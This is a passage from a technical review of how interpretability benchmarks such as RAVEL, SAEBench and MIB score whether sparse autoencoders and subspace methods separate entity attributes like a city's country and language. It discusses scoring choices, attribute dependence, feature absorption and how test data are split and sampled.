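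Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging SAEBench's eight metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and the result would hide trade-offs. The disentangle score has the same problem on a smaller scale. It weights cause and isolation equally, so a failure to change the target counts as much as an equally frequent side effect. A researcher who wants to edit one fact safely might care much more about isolation, while one who wants to find everything the model uses to represent country might care more about cause.

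The simplest remedy is to report both scores. For example, *AdaptiveK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, gives a cause score of 0.6 and an isolation score of 0.65 alongside the average. This shows that the SAE is middling at both tasks, whereas an average of about 0.63 could also come from a cause score of 0.3 and an isolation score of 0.95. Reporting the scores for doing nothing and for a complete swap on the same pairs would also help. Both take little compute, and they show how high a score can be on that dataset without separating the attributes.

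### Third answers, other wordings and near misses

The scores also depend on which answers count as correct. Suppose a researcher copies the country feature from Tokyo to Paris, and the model then places Paris in China instead of Japan. The cause test counts this as a failure, just as it would if the model still answered "France". But "France" suggests that the feature had too little effect, while "China" suggests that it carried some information about the region but not enough to identify the country. "China" could also mean that the intervention damaged the activation.

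Third answers also make the isolation score ambiguous. The score falls equally whether the model says that Parisians speak Japanese or Spanish. If it says Japanese, the country feature has carried over Tokyo's language, but if it says Spanish, the activation may just be damaged.

A researcher can distinguish these cases by counting how often the answer is the base's value, the source's value or something else. Huang and colleagues do part of this for cities by measuring how often copying a feature for one attribute also transfers the source's value of another. With DAS, copying the continent feature also transferred the source's timezone 62 per cent of the time, so these failures were real leaks.

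The distinction matters particularly for SAEs, because decoding introduces its own errors. Mueller and colleagues add the base activation's reconstruction error back in MIB. Karvonen and colleagues leave it out of SAEBench's RAVEL test, because including it lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. Perhaps the error contained information about the base city that counteracted the change.

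A more ordinary problem is that a correct answer may be worded unexpectedly. A check for "Netherlands" would reject "Holland". Huang and colleagues relaxed the matching for some attributes when they tested which facts Llama2-7B could produce correctly. They accepted latitudes and longitudes within 2 degrees of the true value, allowed variations in how the model transcribed a pronunciation, and judged definitions and job duties by hand.

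Looser matching prevents unfair failures, but it can also create new matching pairs. With a margin of 2 degrees, if the base city is at latitude 49 and the source city is at 47, an answer of 48 would count as a success whether the intervention was supposed to change the latitude or preserve it. If a researcher uses this margin to score interventions, p(latitude) has to include pairs whose accepted ranges overlap as well as pairs with identical values.

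A check that looks only at the first token can have the same effect. "United States" and "United Kingdom" both begin with "United", so the check would treat them as the same country. Most timezones begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Tokyo", so a first-token test of timezone is largely a test of continent. Huang and colleagues mention these shared names in discussing why timezone is hard to separate from other attributes. MIB reduces the problem by having the model generate two tokens, and its RAVEL task doesn't include timezones.

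Even a perfect check of the model's top answer misses changes in its confidence. Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.90 and "Japanese" 0.05 before an intervention on country, and 0.51 and 0.48 afterwards. The isolation test counts this as a complete success because the top answer is still "French", although the intervention has nearly reversed the answer. If these were the probabilities of "France" and "Japan" on a cause test, the same shift would count as a complete failure. A graded measure would record the shift in both cases. For example, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first rises from −2.89 to −0.06.

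Muratore and Mathis found large differences of this kind. They copied subspaces between multiple-choice science questions in Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the model then gave the source question's answer. A subspace trained to reproduce the model's probabilities for all four options succeeded in 94.8 per cent of cases, and one trained only on the model's top option succeeded in 92.9 per cent. The success rates were similar, but the KL divergence between the source's probabilities and the resulting ones, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.020 for the first subspace and 0.117 for the second.

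In one MIB task, the model's top answer is almost useless for comparing methods. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and methods try to find where it represents which name is repeated. Changing this information alone doesn't change which name the model should give. Muratore and Mathis found that doing nothing scores 100 per cent on a top-answer test and a random subspace scores 99.4. Mueller and colleagues therefore compare the model's logits, the raw scores that determine its probabilities. They take the difference between the two names' logits and measure its squared error from the difference that a simple causal model predicts. Doing nothing has an error of 5.39, a random subspace 3.69 and DAS 2.08 (or 2.93 in Muratore and Mathis's attempt to reproduce it).

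Graded measures have drawbacks too, because they require a list of candidate answers and the result can depend on that list. For RAVEL, Muratore and Mathis listed the possible values of all three attributes and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each. On questions about continent, the correct value had the highest probability on the list for only 43.8 per cent of prompts. Scoring only the top answer requires no list and reflects what a user of the model would see. It is a reasonable main score, but adding a graded measure would show whether an isolation score of 0.95 comes from answers whose probabilities barely changed or from answers that were close to being replaced.

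## Choosing attributes: entailed, correlated and independent pairs

A feature's isolation score depends on which other attributes a researcher tests. For example, a country feature that always changes the continent but never the language would pass every language test. The score also depends on how the attributes are related. A city's country determines its continent and strongly predicts its language, while its latitude is little help in predicting its longitude. When copying a feature for one attribute also changes another, the interpretation of that failure depends on how the two attributes are related.

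### Kinds of dependence

Take two attributes, A and B, and let P(b | a) be the share of entities with value b for B among those with value a for A. If P(b | a) is always 0 or 1, then A entails B, because knowing A settles B. If P(b | a) equals the overall share of b whatever a is, the two are independent. Anything in between is a correlation. Huang and colleagues chose city attributes that differ widely in this respect:

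| Pair | Dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Country and continent | Country entails continent, but continent does not entail country | A French city is in Europe, but a European city may be in Spain |
| Timezone and country | Timezone predicts country without entailing it | A city on UTC+5:30 is probably in India but may be in Sri Lanka |
| Latitude and longitude | Weakly related, with answers in the same format | "41" could answer either question |

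Real cities don't fit these definitions exactly. Russia has cities in both Europe and Asia, for example, so country does not quite entail continent.

An entailed pair gives a fair isolation test in only one direction. Suppose the intervention targets a city's country, and the test checks that its continent stays the same. Paris and Berlin are on the same continent, so even replacing all of Paris's attributes with Berlin's would pass. The test is informative only if the continents differ, as with Paris and Tokyo, but then passing requires the model to place the city in both Japan and Europe, which is contradictory.

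Now suppose the target is continent and the question asks for the country. Copying the continent feature from Berlin to Paris should leave the correct answer, "France", unchanged. An answer of "Germany" would show that the feature also carries the country.

With a correlated pair, the expected result can be realistic or strange depending on the cities. Copying the country from Toronto to Paris should produce a French-speaking city in Canada, and Montreal is one. Copying it from Tokyo should produce a French-speaking city in Japan, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. RAVEL's scores average over both sorts of item. (Some other datasets let researchers adjust the correlation itself.)

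Latitude and longitude avoid the problem, since a city with Tokyo's latitude and Paris's longitude would be in northern Algeria. If changing the latitude feature also changes the longitude the model gives, the new latitude did not require that change. Because both attributes are written in the same format, the pair also tests whether the feature represents latitude in particular or just a number that the model is about to give.

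RAVEL's verbs are the extreme case of dependence because no two verbs share a value for any attribute, so every attribute entails every other. No method that Huang and colleagues tested had a disentangle score above 51.8 per cent on held-out verbs, barely above the floor of 50 per cent.

### The 2024 heat maps

Huang and colleagues also examined the city attributes pair by pair. They copied the feature for each attribute between cities in Llama2-7B and recorded how often the model then gave the source city's value for each of the six attributes. The results form two heat maps, one for DAS, which they trained only to change the target attribute, and one for MDAS, which they also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged. Perfectly separated features would score high on the diagonal, where the copied and tested attributes are the same, and near zero elsewhere.

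With DAS, copying the feature for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone, partly because both are easy to change. Continent has only six values, so a little information about the region is enough to change the answer, and most timezone names begin with a continent. With MDAS, the off-diagonal scores were small. The main exceptions were that country still changed with language, and latitude with longitude.

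All five supervised methods failed to separate the same two pairs. The methods were DAS, MDAS, DBM, its multi-task version MDBM, and a relaxed linear adversarial probe, which looks for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute. Huang and colleagues report that language and continent can be separated, but this seems to depend on the method, since the DAS features changed the continent whichever attribute they targeted.

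Five methods agree, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model and not from the search for features. This is weaker evidence than five independent experiments would give, because all the methods used the same cities, correlations and model.

The scores for held-out cities, in per cent, show what MDAS gained and lost:

| Target | DAS cause | DAS isolation | MDAS cause | MDAS isolation |
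|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

MDAS improved isolation most for country and language, but it changed every target attribute less often than DAS did. For language, this shortfall was even larger on held-out prompts, where MDAS scored 90.3 per cent for isolation but only 20.0 per cent for cause.

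These averages also limit how strong the remaining links can be. The MDAS latitude feature lost an average of 8.6 points of isolation across five other attributes, or 43 points in total. Even if every failure had fallen on longitude, the model would have kept the right longitude 57 per cent of the time. For country, the total is 86.5 points, so the average does not rule out the language changing almost every time.

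The scores also varied with depth in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. The MDAS country feature had a fairly high cause score from layer 8 onwards, while its isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the disentangle score peaked. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles the attributes as it processes the city. A feature's isolation score can also rise because the feature has less effect on the output, for instance if the model has already passed the city's attributes on to later tokens. But the country feature still changed the country about two-thirds of the time at layer 16, so a weaker effect can't fully explain the rise.

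### Results on newer models

These findings come from one model released in 2023, and later studies have repeated only parts of the analysis. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested continent, country and language on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found country the hardest to isolate, with the lowest score averaged over layers for all four methods that select features. This is consistent with its low DAS score on Llama2-7B.

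Much of that ranking comes from the floor, however. The random subspaces that Muratore and Mathis copied between cities also scored highest on continent and lowest on country. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance from the random score to 100 per cent DAS covers. The scores are for the best layer:

| Target | Gemma: random | Gemma: DAS | Distance covered | Llama: random | Llama: DAS | Distance covered |
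|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62 | 85 | 61% | 62 | 83 | 55% |
| Country | 51 | 67 | 33% | 51 | 64 | 27% |
| Language | 55 | 70 | 33% | 57 | 70 | 30% |

By this measure, country and language are about equally hard and continent is much easier. This is consistent with the 2024 result that country and language are hard to separate from each other, but doesn't confirm it, because MIB's single accuracy per target doesn't show which other attribute changed. MIB also doesn't include latitude and longitude, the other difficult pair.

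The evidence only partly supports the layer result. On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, DAS located country best at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompts asked for an attribute. With Wikipedia sources, accuracy was lower and rose from the early layers to the middle ones. This accuracy combines cause and isolation, so either could explain the rise.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, looked more closely at the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained MDAS to separate language from country, continent and timezone, but it was only 14.3 per cent accurate on held-out interventions. To find out where it worked, they drew a graph that linked two prompts only if copying the feature between them gave the expected answer in both directions. About 10 per cent of the possible links were present. The graph had two dense groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking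 cities, within which about 98 per cent of interventions succeeded.

Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated language by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters. A simpler possibility is that the feature carried almost no information about language. Even an intervention with no effect succeeds between two English-speaking cities. The 10 per cent of links is also close to the chance that two cities share a language, which is about 10 per cent based on MIB's random scores. English and Spanish could then stand out just because they are the languages of many cities. Either way, the outcome resembles the 2024 result on held-out prompts, where MDAS preserved the other attributes but seldom changed the language.

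In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result by combining MDAS with a learned mask on Gemma-2-2B. Their disentangle score was 0.87 across three city attributes and three laureate attributes. If the six count equally, country and language must average at least 0.61, even if the other four have perfect scores. So the two can be at least partly separated in this model.

A method that adapts to each prompt can also achieve high isolation. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to read a description such as "the country of a city" and choose the tokens and the subspace for each intervention. HyperDAS set a new record on RAVEL with Llama3-8B. But a network that is given both the target and the question could pass every isolation test by intervening only when the two match. Sun and colleagues masked the base prompt to guard against such a trivial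 solution. Even so, a subspace that varies with the prompts is weaker evidence of separate attributes than one that stays fixed.

### From low isolation to entangled features

Researchers often infer from a low isolation score that a feature for one attribute also carries another. Written out in full, the inference needs five premises:

1. The model knows the other attribute for both entities, and the two values differ.
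2. The method found the best feature available and left out whatever the target did not need.
3. Copying the feature changed nothing outside it.
4. The later layers do not work out the other attribute from the one that changed.
5. The other attribute ought to stay the same when the target changes.

Filtering the prompts and removing matching pairs control for the model's knowledge. It is harder to establish whether the method found the best feature, and the main evidence is what other methods achieve. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the MDAS country feature changed the country almost as often as the SAE feature did, with about twice the isolation score. The model therefore represented the country in a way that allowed it to be changed with far fewer side effects. Most of the SAE's low isolation must come from its latents or from how Huang and colleagues selected them.

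#### Overlapping directions

An SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, raising one latent by 10 also moves the activation by 2 along the other's direction. Changing the "France" latent may therefore affect a later layer that reads the "French" direction, even though the intervention didn't change the "French" latent.

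In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper limit on such side effects for a simplified linear model. The part of the limit due to the intervention grows with the mean squared overlap between directions and with the square of the change. They then trained SAEs with a penalty on overlap, placed them in Gemma-2-2B, and fine-tuned the language model around them. To test the SAEs, they swapped latents that represent men's first names in arithmetic problems, using 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The model used the new name in about 62 per cent of cases without the penalty and about 75 per cent with the strongest penalty. It solved the problems about equally well in both conditions.

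The evidence that the rest of the text changed less is weaker. A measure of how much of the original wording survived rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the largest penalty, and smaller penalties lowered it. Miller and colleagues also point out that the name is irrelevant to the answer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that overlap causes side effects, but it doesn't show how much overlap contributes to them when the two concepts are as closely related as a city's country and language.

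#### Computing one attribute from another

A model may store a city's country at layer 8 and use it to compute the language at layer 12. Copying the country at layer 8 would then change the language even if the feature contained only the country. The isolation score would be low because of how the model computes its answers, and no featurizer at layer 8 could raise the score without blocking that computation.

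The rise in isolation between layers 8 and 16 is consistent with that explanation, because by layer 16 the language is already in place and changing the country comes too late to affect it. The rise is also consistent with the model storing country and language together at first and separating them later. We can't tell which explanation is right from the layer result alone.

Neither RAVEL nor MIB is designed to answer the question. MIB compares the language model with a simple causal model that looks up continent, country and language separately, then outputs the one the prompt asks for. None of the three affects the others, so the causal model cannot represent language being inferred from country.

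Cities whose language is unusual for their country could help. Suppose a researcher copies the country feature from Montreal to Tokyo and then asks what people in Tokyo speak:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Japanese | The feature changed the country without changing the language |
| French | The feature carried Montreal's own language |
| English | A later layer inferred the language from "Canada" |

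A model is also likely to default to English if the intervention has damaged its activation, so the test would need other cities too. Geneva would work, since most people in Switzerland speak German but most people in Geneva speak French. The usual scoring counts both "French" and "English" as failures, so it does not capture the distinction.

#### When one fact implies the other

If an intervention changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan, and the model then gives Asia as the continent, RAVEL counts this as an isolation failure, even though Asia is the only continent consistent with Japan. Calling this entanglement would treat a correct inference as a defect in the feature.

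Research on ripple effects treats further changes as correct when they follow from a change to one fact, as in Cohen and colleagues' example of moving Rome to France. Huang and colleagues use the same term for the attribute pairs that MDAS could not separate, and describe the ripple effects as seemingly unavoidable. This leaves open whether the feature carried both attributes or the model inferred one from the other. Inference can't be assumed, because edited models often fail to make such inferences.

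Being in Japan implies being in Asia but not the reverse, which gives a way to check whether a continent feature also carries the country. If copying the feature from Tokyo makes the model place Paris in Japan, the feature must have carried more than the continent, because the model had no other reason to prefer Japan to China or India. The same check works for language and country, since a Spanish-speaking city could be in Mexico or Peru.

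Latitude and longitude are the best evidence of entanglement in the 2024 heat maps because a new latitude implies no particular longitude. Yet copying the latitude feature often produced the source city's longitude, so the feature must have contained information about that longitude. It may have carried enough information to identify the source city, and later layers could then have retrieved the longitude. Even in that case, the feature would have failed to isolate latitude.

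### Feature absorption

Entailed attributes are especially hard for SAEs because of feature absorption, a side effect of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate it with India and Asia. An SAE with a latent for each would activate both on an Indian city, although "India" already implies "Asia". It can use one fewer active latent for that city if the "India" latent also represents "Asia" and the "Asia" latent activates only on Asian cities outside India.

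The standard SAE loss favours this for the same reason that it favours merging two concepts that always appear together. Suppose again that the two directions are perpendicular, each with strength 1, and that 30 per cent of the Asian cities in the training data are Indian. With two separate latents, the sparsity penalty is 2 for an Indian city and 1 for any other Asian city, which averages 1.3. If the "India" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it reconstructs an Indian city just as well by itself, with a penalty of √2, and the average falls to about 1.12.

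Absorption leaves no good choice of latents for changing the continent. Suppose a researcher wants to copy the continent from Delhi to Paris. The "Asia" latent is zero for Delhi, so copying it does not transfer Asia. Copying the "India" latent as well transfers Asia but also India, so the isolation test for country fails. Changing the country is also a problem, because copying the "India" latent pushes the continent towards Asia.

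A subspace method such as DAS does not have this restriction. The directions for India and Asia are still separate in the activation, so DAS can pick out one without the other. An SAE feature can only include or exclude whole latents, so it can fail to separate attributes that the language model represents separately. This makes a hierarchy such as country and continent a hard test for SAEs in particular.

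SAEBench measures absorption separately, using the first letters of words. A "starts with S" latent might activate on 95 per cent of words that begin with S but not on the rest, because other latents represent the letter for those words. For each word, the metric measures how much the main latents and the absorbing latents contribute to the direction that a trained classifier uses to recognise the letter. The absorption score is the absorbing latents' share of the total, so if the main latents contribute 3 units and the absorbing ones 1, the score is 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues often found such partial absorption, in which the main latent still activates weakly.

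Some evidence links absorption and RAVEL scores. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine concepts at the same time, did best on both at the usual levels of sparsity. Allowing more active latents per token also improved both scores. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into each latent.

Other results count against a simple link. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint to the training of Batch TopK SAEs. The constraint reduced absorption and feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower latents, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same. The reduction in absorption may have been too small to change the score, since Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption. Results on first letters may also be a poor guide to what happens with countries and continents.

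MIB's results don't suggest that absorption is the main problem either. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE scored 72 per cent on continent, 10 points above a random subspace, while DAS scored 23 points above it. On country, the SAE scored 5 points above the random subspace and DAS scored 16 points above it. As a share of DAS's gain, the SAE's gain was no smaller on continent than on country. These scores don't rule absorption out, because it can harm both attributes, and nobody has measured it directly on RAVEL's cities.

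### What a shorter list of attributes leaves out

RAVEL has 23 attributes across its five entity types, which make 43 pairs within a type. SAEBench keeps only country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates, which leaves six pairs. This reduction is understandable, because Karvonen and colleagues wanted each test to be quick, and RAVEL is already the slowest of their metrics at about 45 minutes per SAE.

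All three remaining city pairs involve some dependence, since country entails continent and language is correlated with both. A low isolation score for cities could therefore result as easily from the model inferring one attribute from another as from an entangled feature. The laureate attributes reduce this problem because a laureate's gender doesn't determine their field or country of birth. But no two of the six attributes share an answer format the way latitude and longitude do, so SAEBench can't show whether a feature that encodes one number also encodes another.

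Dropping attributes also changes how the methods compare. One can see this by averaging Huang and colleagues' disentangle scores for held-out entities over only the attributes that SAEBench kept (in per cent):

| Method | Cities, all six | Cities, three kept | Laureates, all five | Laureates, three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 52.8 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 53.5 |
| DAS | 62.1 | 63.0 | 55.5 | 69.6 |
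| MDAS | 73.4 | 74.6 | 60.8 | 72.2 |

The recalculation is approximate because each isolation score still includes the attributes that SAEBench dropped. The city scores barely change, but the laureate scores rise for every method, and MDAS's lead over the SAE grows from about 13 points to 19.

The rise comes from removing award year and birth year, which no method could reliably change for unseen laureates. The cause scores for birth year were all below 3 per cent. There is a case for leaving out such attributes, since a feature that never changes its target can't be used to test whether the target is separate from other attributes. But MDAS changed latitude and longitude each in nearly half of its tests on unseen cities, so a benchmark that included them could measure separation on a pair where neither value implies the other.

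## Choosing entities, prompts and test splits

Benchmarks shorten the list of entities even more than the list of attributes, because an intervention is hard to score unless the model already knew the facts. Suppose a model wrongly places Jatai, a city in Brazil, in Malaysia. If a researcher copies the country feature from Jatai to Paris, the model will answer "Malaysia" even if the feature is perfect, and the intervention will fail the cause test. If Jatai is the base city, an isolation test on its country would fail even without an intervention. Huang and colleagues add that interpretability methods may differ in how they handle wrong answers, which would confound comparisons between them.

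### Filtering by what the model knows

For Llama2-7B, they ranked the entities by accuracy across all templates and the templates by accuracy across all entities, then kept the top of each list:

| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept |
|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 | 90 of 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 | 60 of 100 |
| Verb | 600 of 986 | 40 of 60 |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 | 40 of 60 |
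| Occupation | 400 of 799 | 30 of 50 |

Karvonen and colleagues filtered in the same way for SAEBench. They generated completions for the prompts and kept the 500 entities (about one in seven, for cities) and 90 templates with the highest accuracy.

The cities that pass the filter are probably those mentioned most in the model's training text, so the scores describe well-known places. The model may handle obscure places differently. For example, it might store the language of Paris as a separate fact but infer the language of a small French town from its country. Changing the country would then change the language for the town but not for Paris, and the filter would tend to remove the town.

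Filtering can also make the remaining cities more alike. A model that answers "English" whenever it is unsure will be right about an obscure American town and wrong about an obscure Estonian one. The American town is therefore more likely to stay in the dataset, which increases the share of city pairs with matching values.

Another drawback is that each model gets its own dataset. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues removed the prompts each model got wrong, which left 66.5 per cent of the RAVEL prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. The two sets could have as few as 37 per cent of the original prompts in common, so part of any difference between the models' scores may come from the prompts. Testing both models on the shared prompts would avoid this.

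Instead of filtering, one could keep every entity and treat the model's answer as the correct value. This would include less familiar cities, but also answers that the model copied from an example in the prompt.

### Which token to change

Huang and colleagues intervene at the last token of the entity's name, because by that token the model has processed the whole name and has probably gathered information about the entity. In their example, the last token of "Paris" is "is". Karvonen and colleagues also change only the last token.

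Intervening only on the last token of an entity's name leaves the rest of the name unchanged. Suppose the base city is Buenos Aires, the source city is Tokyo, and the model splits the base name into "Buenos" and "Aires". The intervention changes the activation at "Aires", but "Buenos" already suggests Argentina, and later tokens can attend to it directly. If the model still answers "Argentina", the SAE may nonetheless have represented the country well at "Aires".

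Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, dropped every city with a multi-token name. After they also removed the cities the model didn't know, only 40 were left. Huang and colleagues kept the longer names. They describe the last-token rule as a simplification for setting baselines, and expect the best methods to use the other tokens as well.

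The choice of token also limits which layers are usable, because intervening on the city's token has little effect once the model has moved its information to later tokens. The cause score then falls towards 0 and the isolation score rises towards 1, as they would with no intervention.

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, DAS scores declined after layer 7. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute this to knowledge moving away from the city's token. Karvonen and colleagues ran into the same problem when measuring feature absorption. An earlier version of the absorption metric relied on the effect of removing a latent, but that effect disappears in later layers, so they replaced it with a measure that doesn't depend on the model's output.

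Very early layers can be unsuitable too. In Llama2-7B, features that MDAS found in early layers rarely changed the answer for unseen entities. Huang and colleagues used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four entity types.

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and used the better one at each layer. Using the prompt's last token makes later layers usable, but the activation there may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than a fact about the city. If the source prompt is "People in Tokyo speak", copying the whole activation from a late layer is likely to produce "Japanese" whatever the base prompt asks. A score from MIB is therefore not directly comparable with one from SAEBench, even for the same SAE and attribute.

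### Holding out entities or templates

RAVEL has two settings for testing whether a feature generalizes. In the Entity setting, Huang and colleagues randomly assign 50 per cent of the entities to training, 25 per cent to validation and 25 per cent to testing, and use the same templates throughout. In the Context setting, they divide the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and use the same entities throughout.

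The Entity setting tests whether what a method finds about countries holds for cities outside its training set. With 800 cities, the training set has 400 and the test set has another 200. The Context setting tests whether a feature still works when a question about a city from the training set is worded in a new way.

High accuracy on entities seen in training may not carry over to new ones. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from Llama2-7B's activations at layer 7. Every classifier was at least 99 per cent accurate on entities seen in training when they appeared in new templates. On unseen cities, accuracy was 96 per cent for continent, 78 for country, 60 for language, 18 for latitude and 13 for longitude.

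A classifier trained on Paris can give its latitude just by recognising Paris. The same shortcut gives perfect accuracy on the past tense of familiar verbs. The classifier tested on unseen verbs scored zero because each past tense belongs to a single verb, so the right answers never appeared in its training data.

The interventions show a similar gap for some attributes but not all (scores in per cent):

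| Method and attribute | Unseen entities: cause | Unseen entities: isolation | Unseen templates: cause | Unseen templates: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS, laureate's country of birth | 28.0 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
| DAS, colour of an object | 28.7 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| MDAS, country of a city | 65.6 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| SAE, continent of a city | 15.2 | 82.5 | 28.9 | 65.6 |

MDAS learned to change the birth country of laureates it had trained on, but it mostly failed to do so for other laureates. For the country of a city, its cause score was similar with new cities and with new templates, but its isolation score was worse with new templates. Neither new entities nor new templates are consistently harder, so a method needs to pass both tests.

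The Entity setting was also a stricter test of SAEs in 2024 than it would be today. Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on Wikipedia sentences chosen because they mention entities from the training set. The SAEs in SAEBench and MIB were trained on large, general text corpora, which probably mention every well-known city. For these SAEs, holding out cities mainly tests whether the choice of latents generalizes.

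Neither setting tests unseen cities in unseen templates. The version of RAVEL on Hugging Face has separate training, validation and test sets for both entities and templates, so a researcher could pair the test entities with the test templates. Mueller and colleagues similarly divided the templates, names, objects and places in MIB's task about repeated names so that no two splits share any of them.

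### The same city in training and test

A researcher can also split the data by pairs of cities. Take Paris, Tokyo, Lima and Cairo, which form 12 ordered pairs, and put nine in training and these three in the test:

| Test pair | Training pairs that contain the same cities |
|---|---|
| Paris, from Tokyo | Paris from Lima; Cairo from Tokyo |
| Tokyo, from Lima | Tokyo from Cairo; Paris from Lima |
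| Cairo, from Paris | Cairo from Lima; Tokyo from Paris |

No pair appears twice, but training has already covered every city in the test, both as a base and as a source.

This matters when a method learns a binary mask, which specifies whether to copy each latent's value. Suppose the SAE has no latents for countries but has one for each of these four cities, and changing a city's latent mainly affects the country. A mask that includes all four will pass every cause test in both sets. If the source is then Osaka, the mask turns the Paris latent off and turns nothing on, so nothing in this edit would make the model answer "Japan". Only a test with new cities would reveal that the mask is just a list of these four.

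Chaudhary and Geiger split their pairs this way to give SAEs the best chance of success. With so few cities, keeping the test cities out of training would leave few pairs for testing. Forty cities form 1,560 ordered pairs of different cities. If a researcher reserves ten cities for testing, 870 pairs remain for training and 90 for testing, and the other 600 are unusable because they mix the two groups. Larger datasets don't have this problem. The 200 test cities in RAVEL's Entity setting form 39,800 pairs.

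Karvonen and colleagues train each mask on 7,000 examples and test it on another 3,000, but they don't say whether the two sets share cities. If the sets do, SAEBench's scores measure how well a mask works on cities from its training set.

How much this inflates scores is unclear, because no study of SAEs on RAVEL has compared a split by pairs with a split by cities on the same SAE. The laureate results show that familiarity can matter a great deal for a learned subspace. A binary mask is less able to fit individual entities because it can only include or exclude existing latents, but an SAE with tens of thousands of latents still allows many combinations.

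### Which pairs to draw

Drawing pairs at random gives most weight to common attribute values. Suppose a test has 100 cities, with 60 in Europe, 30 in Asia and 10 in Africa, and an SAE has latents for Europe and Asia but none for Africa. Copying the two latents from one city to the other changes the continent correctly between Europe and Asia, but fails whenever exactly one of the cities is African.

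To rebalance the test, a researcher can first draw two different continents, with every combination equally likely, and then draw a city from each. The table shows how the three ways of drawing pairs affect the cause score:

| Continents in the pair | Outcome | All random pairs | Random pairs that differ | Rebalanced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Pass | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Europe and Asia | Pass | 36% | 67% | 33% |
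| Europe and Africa | Fail | 12% | 22% | 33% |
| Asia and Africa | Fail | 6% | 11% | 33% |
| **Cause score** | | **0.82** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

The same latents score 0.82 or 0.33 depending on the sampling. Removing the matching pairs is clearly right, but rebalancing is more a matter of judgement because it replaces an average over cities with an average over continents.

The rebalanced test also relies heavily on a few cities. In 3,000 rebalanced pairs, each African city appears about 200 times and each European city about 33 times. If one of the ten African cities is Alexandria, which the model might mistake for the American city of the same name, that city affects almost 7 per cent of the test. Reporting the score for each pair of continents would show the missing latent without requiring a choice between the two averages.

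Gender is even more imbalanced. If 6 per cent of the laureates were women, 89 per cent of random pairs would share a gender, and only about 340 of 3,000 pairs could show whether an intervention had changed it. The imbalance also affects training, because adding a latent to the mask helps little if that latent matters in few training examples.

For isolation tests, the two cities should usually differ in both the target attribute and the attribute the prompt asks about. Copying the continent feature from Tokyo to Paris, for example, can show whether changing the continent has side effects. Copying it from Berlin to Paris can reveal that the feature also carries the country, but it can't test the side effects of changing the continent, because both cities are in Europe and latents that represent only the continent will barely change.

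Source prompts need balancing too. In MIB, half ask about a different attribute than the base prompt does, and half are Wikipedia sentences. Mueller and colleagues warn that simpler sampling can leave out crucial cases.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much SAEBench's scores vary by chance by running the RAVEL test on one SAE with five random seeds. The disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the disentangle score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, isolation must have fallen by nearly the same amount whenever cause rose. Some masks therefore made larger changes than others, but they all separated the attributes about equally well.

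This steadiness doesn't show that the choice of cities is unimportant. SAEBench picks entities and templates by the model's accuracy, so all five runs probably used the same ones. The runs probably also shared most of their test pairs. Even with 3,000 new test examples for each of the six attributes, sampling error alone would give the disentangle score a standard deviation of about 0.003.

### Popularity, name length and wording

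There is almost no direct evidence on whether separation depends on how well known an entity is or how many tokens its name has. Huang and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, and Mueller and colleagues all filter by accuracy, but none breaks the scores down by popularity. Chaudhary and Geiger removed the longer names without testing the SAEs on them.

MIB provides a little more evidence on prompts. Its scores for country on Gemma-2-2B were generally lower with Wikipedia source prompts, but this concerns the type of source prompt, not the wording of the question. RAVEL's Context setting compares familiar wordings with new ones, but RAVEL doesn't report separate scores for ordinary sentences and JSON, or for prompts with and without examples.

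Filling these gaps within the filtered set would take little extra computation, because each test result already comes with a base entity, a source entity and a template. A researcher could group existing results by name length, template, or how often the name appears in a large text sample. Extending the comparison to obscure entities would require new tests on enough lesser-known cities whose attributes the model still gets right.

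## Selecting the latents that stand for an attribute

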